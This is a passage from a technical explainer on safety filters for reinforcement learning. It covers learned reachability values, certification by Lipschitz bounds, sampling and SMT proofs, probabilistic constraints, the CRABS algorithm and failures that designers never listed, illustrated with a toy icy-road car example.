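On average, the filter helped even on a robot it had not trained on, but it made the Piper robot collide more often. Two of the robots did better with a filter that had never trained on them than with one that had. Each figure in the last column comes from a single trained filter, so differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern.

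The filter also lowered the task success rate, from 32.2% without it to 23.7% on the training robots and 29.4% on the unfamiliar ones. A simpler version of the network, without the link speeds and the special treatment of distances, had about the same collision rates and higher success rates. The full version's clearest advantage was on the unfamiliar Franka-Panda, which has seven joints per arm while the other robots have six. On that robot, the simpler version raised the collision rate to 76%.

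A short horizon may contribute to the remaining collisions. The filter makes 25 decisions a second with a discount factor of 0.9, so a collision one second ahead gets about 7% of full weight. As with the car at a low discount factor, the network can then rate a state as safe when a collision is already unavoidable.

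## What guarantee remains when the safety function is learned from data?

A filter that uses an exact safety value never lets the car enter an irrecoverable state. The filters in *CrossSafe* used learned values, and robots collided in about 40% of runs even with a filter trained on those same robots. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes a function that solves the safety recursion in every state. Training produces a network that roughly solves it in the states it has seen.

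### One wrong label is enough

At each step, a filter permits only actions that lead from one state with a non-negative safety value to another. Its guarantee therefore depends on the value having the correct sign in each state the car reaches.

Suppose a network gets every sign right except at (3, 3), where it outputs 0.2 instead of −0.5. On a road 250 cells long, it classifies 999 of the 1,000 states correctly. But if the policy accelerates at (6, 2), the filter lets the car move to (3, 3), and the car crashes two steps later. This happens in every run if every run passes through (6, 2).

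Wrongly rejecting a safe state does much less harm than wrongly accepting an unsafe one. If the network wrongly rejects (4, 3), the best return from (10, 2) falls only from 8.049 to 7.805. *ConDR* (2026), a paper on cautious learned reachability, makes the same distinction for networks that approximate the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. Overestimating the value makes unsafe states look safe, while underestimating it only enlarges the region the network rejects.

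A designer can use this asymmetry by raising the filter's threshold. If the learned value is never more than 0.3 above the true one, a filter that requires a learned value of at least 0.3 admits no irrecoverable state. The backup policy must also be able to keep the system safe when it starts from any state the filter admits. The 0.3 bound is hard to establish because the largest error on the training data may be far smaller than the largest error across all states.

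### Why errors gather at the edge

In continuous time, whether a controller can keep a system inside a closed region depends only on what happens at the region's boundary, as Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*. By Nagumo's theorem, the controller can do this exactly when, at every point on the boundary, some action moves the system inwards or along the boundary.

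A learned value is least reliable at this boundary. The true value there is close to zero, so a small error can give the learned value the wrong sign, whereas at (10, 2) the error would have to exceed 8.5. Training data are also scarce there, because a competent policy or a careful operator rarely comes close to failing. That is why FISOR treated every state as feasible when Xue and colleagues removed the violations from its training data.

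The task reward makes the problem worse by drawing the agent towards the edge of the recoverable states. The car's best run from (10, 2) passes through (4, 3), one cell from an irrecoverable state. A mistake that random testing would seldom find can therefore lie on the highest-reward route.

In some problems the true value also jumps at the edge. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a point must reach a target while a disturbance pushes it away. The controller eventually succeeds from every position below 0.5 but from none at or above it, so the undiscounted reach-avoid value drops suddenly at 0.5. A standard neural network computes a continuous function, so it cannot reproduce the jump exactly.

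Li and colleagues remove the jump by discounting each margin, as Akametalu and colleagues do. Discounting keeps the sign correct. The point takes longer to succeed the closer it starts to 0.5, so its discounted value decreases gradually to zero instead of jumping.

### Checking a small ball of states

Li and colleagues use the learned policy only to propose a sequence of actions, then check that sequence against the equations of motion instead of taking the sign of the learned value as proof of safety. The check covers every state within a distance $\varepsilon_s$ of a chosen starting state.

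It relies on a *Lipschitz constant* $L$, a limit on how fast two trajectories can separate. If two states are a distance $x$ apart and the same action follows in both, the next states are at most $Lx$ apart. A second constant, $L_w$, does the same for a disturbance of size up to $\varepsilon_w$. After $t$ steps, the real system is therefore at most

$$\Delta_t = L^t\,\varepsilon_s + \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} L^k L_w\,\varepsilon_w$$

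away from the simulated trajectory. If the margin can change by at most $L_g$ per unit of distance, the real margin is at least the simulated margin minus $L_g\Delta_t$. When this lower bound stays positive until the system is certain to be in the target, every state in the ball is safe.

Suppose the car's distance and speed can be any real numbers, and a sensor measures the state as (4, 3) to within 0.05. There is no disturbance, $L$ is about 1.62 and $L_g$ is 1. The target is any state with speed below 1 and a positive margin, since the car can stop at once from there. After three steps of braking, the car simulated from (4, 3) is at rest with a margin of 0.5. The true state then differs from the simulated one by at most 1.62³ × 0.05 ≈ 0.21, and because $L_g$ is 1, the same bound holds for the margin. Every car that starts within 0.05 of (4, 3) therefore stops in time.

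With a sensor error of 0.15, the formula gives 0.64 and the check fails. But the distance can be off by at most 0.48, so every car would still stop in time. The formula is too cautious because it uses the fastest possible separation at every step, and the excess grows quickly. After ten steps, it gives a bound of 123-fold error growth, while the true factor is about 10.

Li and colleagues also offer a tighter check. It uses second-order cone programming, a type of optimisation that computers solve efficiently, to search for the worst margin among all trajectories the bounds allow. Both checks ran in real time, about ten times a second, in tests on two problems too large to solve on a grid. A small drone had to overtake another on the way to a gate (12 state dimensions), and a car had to overtake on a road with oncoming traffic (10 dimensions).

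| Where the run started | Drones: success rate | Highway: success rate |
|---|---|---|
| In the region the network labelled safe | 88.9% | 99.2% |
| In the region certified by cone programming | 100% | 100% |

The first row shows why the extra check matters, because one drone start in nine failed although the network had labelled it safe, even under random rather than worst-case disturbances. The results in the second row agree with the proof, but the guarantee comes from the proof and holds only if the equations and the disturbance bound are correct.

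The time each check takes grows moderately with the number of dimensions, but the number of checks needed to cover a whole region grows exponentially. With ten balls along each dimension, a 12-dimensional region needs about $10^{12}$ balls, each with its own check. A robot can avoid this by checking only the ball around its current state as it moves.

### Certificates from sampled runs

Sampling can check a larger region at once if the designer accepts a weaker statement. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, draw $N$ random states from the region that a network labels safe. They simulate the learned safety policy from each one and count the failures, $k$. They then choose an unsafe share $\varepsilon$ and a small probability $\beta$ such that

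$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\,\varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta .$$

The left side is the probability of seeing at most $k$ failures if a share $\varepsilon$ of the states fail. With confidence $1-\beta$, at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the region is unsafe.

Suppose an engineer wants to show that at most one state in 1,000 is unsafe, and accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the sample misleads. If no run fails, the condition becomes $0.999^N \le 10^{-6}$, so

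$$N \ge \frac{\ln 10^{-6}}{\ln 0.999} \approx 13{,}808.6,$$

and 13,809 runs are enough. With one failure the engineer needs about 16,700 runs, and with ten about 34,400. Greater confidence is cheap, since lowering $\beta$ to $10^{-16}$ takes only 36,823 runs without a failure. A lower unsafe share is expensive. One state in a million requires 13.8 million runs.

The number of state dimensions does not appear in the formula. Lin and Bansal applied it to a nine-dimensional system of three cars that must not collide. Lowering the guarantee from 99.999% to 99.974% let them enlarge the certified region's volume from 0.56 to 0.81 on their scale. They also prove that *split conformal prediction*, a common method that measures a model's errors on held-out data and sets a margin that covers most of them, reduces to the same kind of sampling guarantee.

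A policy can fail often even when the unsafe share is small, because the certificate covers states drawn at random, while the task policy determines which states the car reaches. For example, the network that mislabels only (3, 3) labels 997 states as safe, and a car that always brakes crashes from only one of them. A sample of 13,809 runs would contain about 14 crashes, and the formula would give a correct upper bound of 0.3% on the unsafe share of the region. Yet a policy that accelerates at (6, 2) will steer the car into (3, 3) every time.

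An engineer can instead sample complete runs of the task policy with its filter, from the starting states that will occur in use. The same formula bounds the chance of a crash per run. This bound applies only to that policy, those starting states and that simulator, so the engineer has to repeat the test after any retraining.

### Proving a bound for the whole network

A formal proof covers every state in a chosen domain, including those no sample would hit. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, prove how far a network can be from the true value. If the network violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation by at most $\varepsilon_2$ everywhere, and its values at the final time $T$ are wrong by at most $\varepsilon_1$, then

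$$|\hat V(s,t) - V(s,t)| \le \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2\,(T-t).$$

The right-hand side is a threshold that a filter can use.

The proof of the two bounds uses an *SMT solver*, a program that either finds values that satisfy a formula or proves that none exist. The solver searches for a state and time at which the network breaks a bound. If it finds one, training continues with extra samples near that point, and the solver tries again. The solver may report a counterexample that does not actually break a bound, but if it reports none, both bounds hold at every state and time searched.

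Their worked example is a point whose controller sets its acceleration, so the state has two dimensions, as the car's does. The network had one hidden layer of 16 units. The solver took 1,367 seconds to prove a total error bound of 0.30. Two further proofs lowered the bound to 0.243, taking 2,735 and 5,537 seconds. At 0.219 the solver found a counterexample, and more training did not bring the error low enough.

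Even the best of these bounds, 0.243, is loose. The function that the network approximates never falls below −0.5 under the paper's formula, so an error of that size is almost half the function's greatest depth below zero. Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that the solver limits the size of the network.

*Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) proves properties of networks by another method, mixed-integer programming, which combines continuous variables with yes-or-no ones. Many networks consist of units that output either zero or their input, so a yes-or-no variable can represent which one each unit outputs. The number of combinations doubles with every unit, although solvers can rule out most of them early.

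*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) makes verification easier by shrinking the candidate region before the proof begins. It also uses networks to learn the dynamics and the margin function from samples, so a proof about those networks applies to the real machine only if someone bounds the networks' errors.

| Check | What it assumes | What it establishes | Example |
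|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz or cone-programming bounds (Li and colleagues) | Known limits on the dynamics and disturbances | Every state in a small ball reaches the target safely | 12 dimensions, two drones |
| Sampled runs (Lin and Bansal) | An accurate simulator and random sampling | At most a chosen share of the region is unsafe, with high confidence | 9 dimensions, three cars |
| SMT proof (Solanki and colleagues) | Known equations and a small network | The error is below a bound everywhere in the domain | 2 dimensions, one moving point |

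Learning has been applied to much larger systems than any of these checks have. The survey by Ganai and colleagues lists a safe reinforcement learning method that uses reachability on a system with random dynamics and 76 state dimensions.

### When the outcome depends on chance

Reachability analysis assumes the worst disturbance within its bounds, so it can find that no state is safe. On the icy road, only parked cars are safe in the worst case. If a gust could also push a parked car one cell forward at any step, enough gusts would push any car into the wall, and the safe region would be empty. Ganai and colleagues call such results excessively conservative and regard safety guarantees for random dynamics as an open area of research.

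*Probabilistic reachability* measures how likely failure is under the safest policy. If a gust occurs with probability 0.001 at each step, a car parked one cell from the wall has a 9.5% chance of hitting it within 100 steps, and a car parked two cells away has a 0.5% chance. The worst-case analysis treats the two cars alike. The time limit is essential because without it, both cars will eventually crash with probability 1.

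Unlike an ordinary feasible region, a region that limits the probability of failure is one that the system can leave by chance alone. With a tolerance of 0.05 and no gusts, the icy road's region contains (7, 3), where the smallest possible probability of a crash is 0.037. But if the car brakes there and the brakes have no effect, it arrives at (4, 3), where the probability is 0.271, and no filter can prevent this. The 0.037 already includes that possibility, but it holds only if the car keeps driving as safely as it can, so any risk it takes for reward adds to that probability.

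An engineer can also apply Lin and Bansal's formula to a single state by counting runs instead of states. 59 runs without a crash are enough to show with 95% confidence that the probability of a crash from (7, 3) is below 0.05. But if the true probability is 0.037, 59 runs in a row will be crash-free only about one time in nine, so the engineer will usually need many more runs and have to allow for some crashes.

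An *almost-sure constraint* requires that failure has probability 0. With finitely many states and outcomes, this is the same as worst-case safety, because any sequence of events that can cause failure has a positive probability. The two standards differ when the requirement is to reach a goal. A car whose engine starts on nine tries in ten will almost surely start eventually, although in the worst case it never does.

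Almost-sure safety is also hard to establish from data. One crash proves that an action is not almost surely safe, but no number of successes proves that it is unless the designer knows a lower bound on the probability of every possible outcome. If that bound is 0.1, the chance of missing a given outcome in 44 trials is below 1%. If outcomes can be arbitrarily rare, no number of trials can guarantee a chance that low.

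Castellano, Min and colleagues extend the condition to accumulated damage in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2022). The total damage in a run must stay within a budget with probability 1. Their agent tracks how much of the budget remains, and a recursion similar to Bellman's gives the smallest budget it needs to act safely from each state.

### Avoiding the first failure

All these checks need a model, a simulator or recorded experience, and an agent with none of these cannot be sure of avoiding failure while it learns. Suppose the car has driven only on clear road, so it cannot know from experience whether there is a wall ahead. If it drives on, it will crash if there is a wall, but if it refuses to, it will learn nothing even if the road is clear.

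On a simple pendulum with a two-dimensional state, the earlier methods that Luo and Ma tested needed at least 80 unsafe runs, because they learned about safety only from the costs they observed. Luo and Ma's own algorithm, CRABS, starts with the failure set and a policy that is already safe. It then repeats four steps:

1. It collects data near the current policy. If none of the exploratory actions it considers passes a safety check, the current policy takes over.
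2. It fits a model of the dynamics to the data.
3. It learns a barrier certificate, a function $h$ whose non-negative values mark the region where the current policy is safe.
4. It improves the policy's reward while keeping the policy inside that region.

The certificate must be non-negative at the starting state $s_0$, negative throughout the failure set, and non-negative after every step that the policy takes from inside the region. Luo and Ma build the first two conditions into the formula

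$$h(s) = 1 - \ln\!\big(1+e^{f(s)-f(s_0)}\big) - B(s),$$

where $f$ is a neural network and $B$ is a function written by hand, close to 0 in typical states outside the failure set and above 1 inside it. At the start, $h$ is about $1-\ln 2 = 0.31$, whatever the network has learned. In the failure set it is always negative.

Only the third condition requires training. The algorithm searches the region for states from which the model predicts the worst next state, and adjusts $f$ to remove these violations. As the model improves, its predictions become less spread out, and the certificate can cover more states.

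Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four tasks with two to four state dimensions. In *Upright*, the agent keeps a pendulum vertical. In *Tilt*, it holds the pendulum at the largest angle its motor can balance. *Move* rewards a cart for travelling far from the centre while its pole stays within about 11° of vertical, and *Swing* rewards large swings that stay below about 86°. The last three tasks reward the agent for approaching the limit.

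CRABS had no violations in four runs of each task, while the four other methods all had many. Two of them, Recovery RL and SQRL, had also received 40,000 recorded steps that included failures, which were not counted in the comparison. CRABS earned reasonable rewards, but soft actor-critic, which has no safety mechanism, earned more on *Move* and *Swing*. When Luo and Ma replaced the learned certificate with a handwritten one, the agent had many violations and low rewards.

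These results do not prove safety. The argument for CRABS, like the guarantee for SMBPO, requires a calibrated model. In the experiments, the model's set of possible next states contains only the mean prediction of each of several networks, and the search for violations may miss some. Luo and Ma say they do not claim an end-to-end formal guarantee. They also found that a sufficiently accurate model is harder to learn in higher dimensions, even for states like those in the data.

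### Failures that nobody listed

CRABS can avoid its first failure only because a person has already defined failure. In the work of Wang and colleagues, the designer likewise chooses the states in which the system must remain. The latent-space filter of Nakamura and colleagues takes its failure set from labelled images, and PROCO takes its failure set from a rule that a language model turns into code.

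Xue and colleagues found that policies were less safe when the language model was DeepSeek R1 than when it was o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro. PROCO's check against recorded violations can expose an omission only if the records already contain that kind of failure.

Suppose a cyclist is waiting three cells in front of the wall, and the failure set contains only the wall. The car's best run from (10, 2) goes through the cyclist and still earns 8.049. A penalty of a million would not change this, because the car never incurs it. The safety value at (10, 2) is still 8.5, so a filter permits the run as well. Sampled runs and formal proofs would also confirm that the car is safe, since both check against the same failure set. To prevent the collision, the designer has to add the cyclist's position to the state and the collision to the failure set.

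Failures can also have causes that the model leaves out. Li and colleagues flew their drones from 50 certified starting states. A few flights crashed because a battery was low or sunlight disturbed the tracking cameras, and the team excluded these flights as outliers. With charged batteries and working cameras, the drone overtook safely from all 50 states. Excluding the crashes is reasonable when testing the certificate, which assumes that the drone has power and an accurate position estimate. Anyone who deploys the drone still has to address such failures, by adding battery charge and sensor faults to the model or by guarding against them separately.
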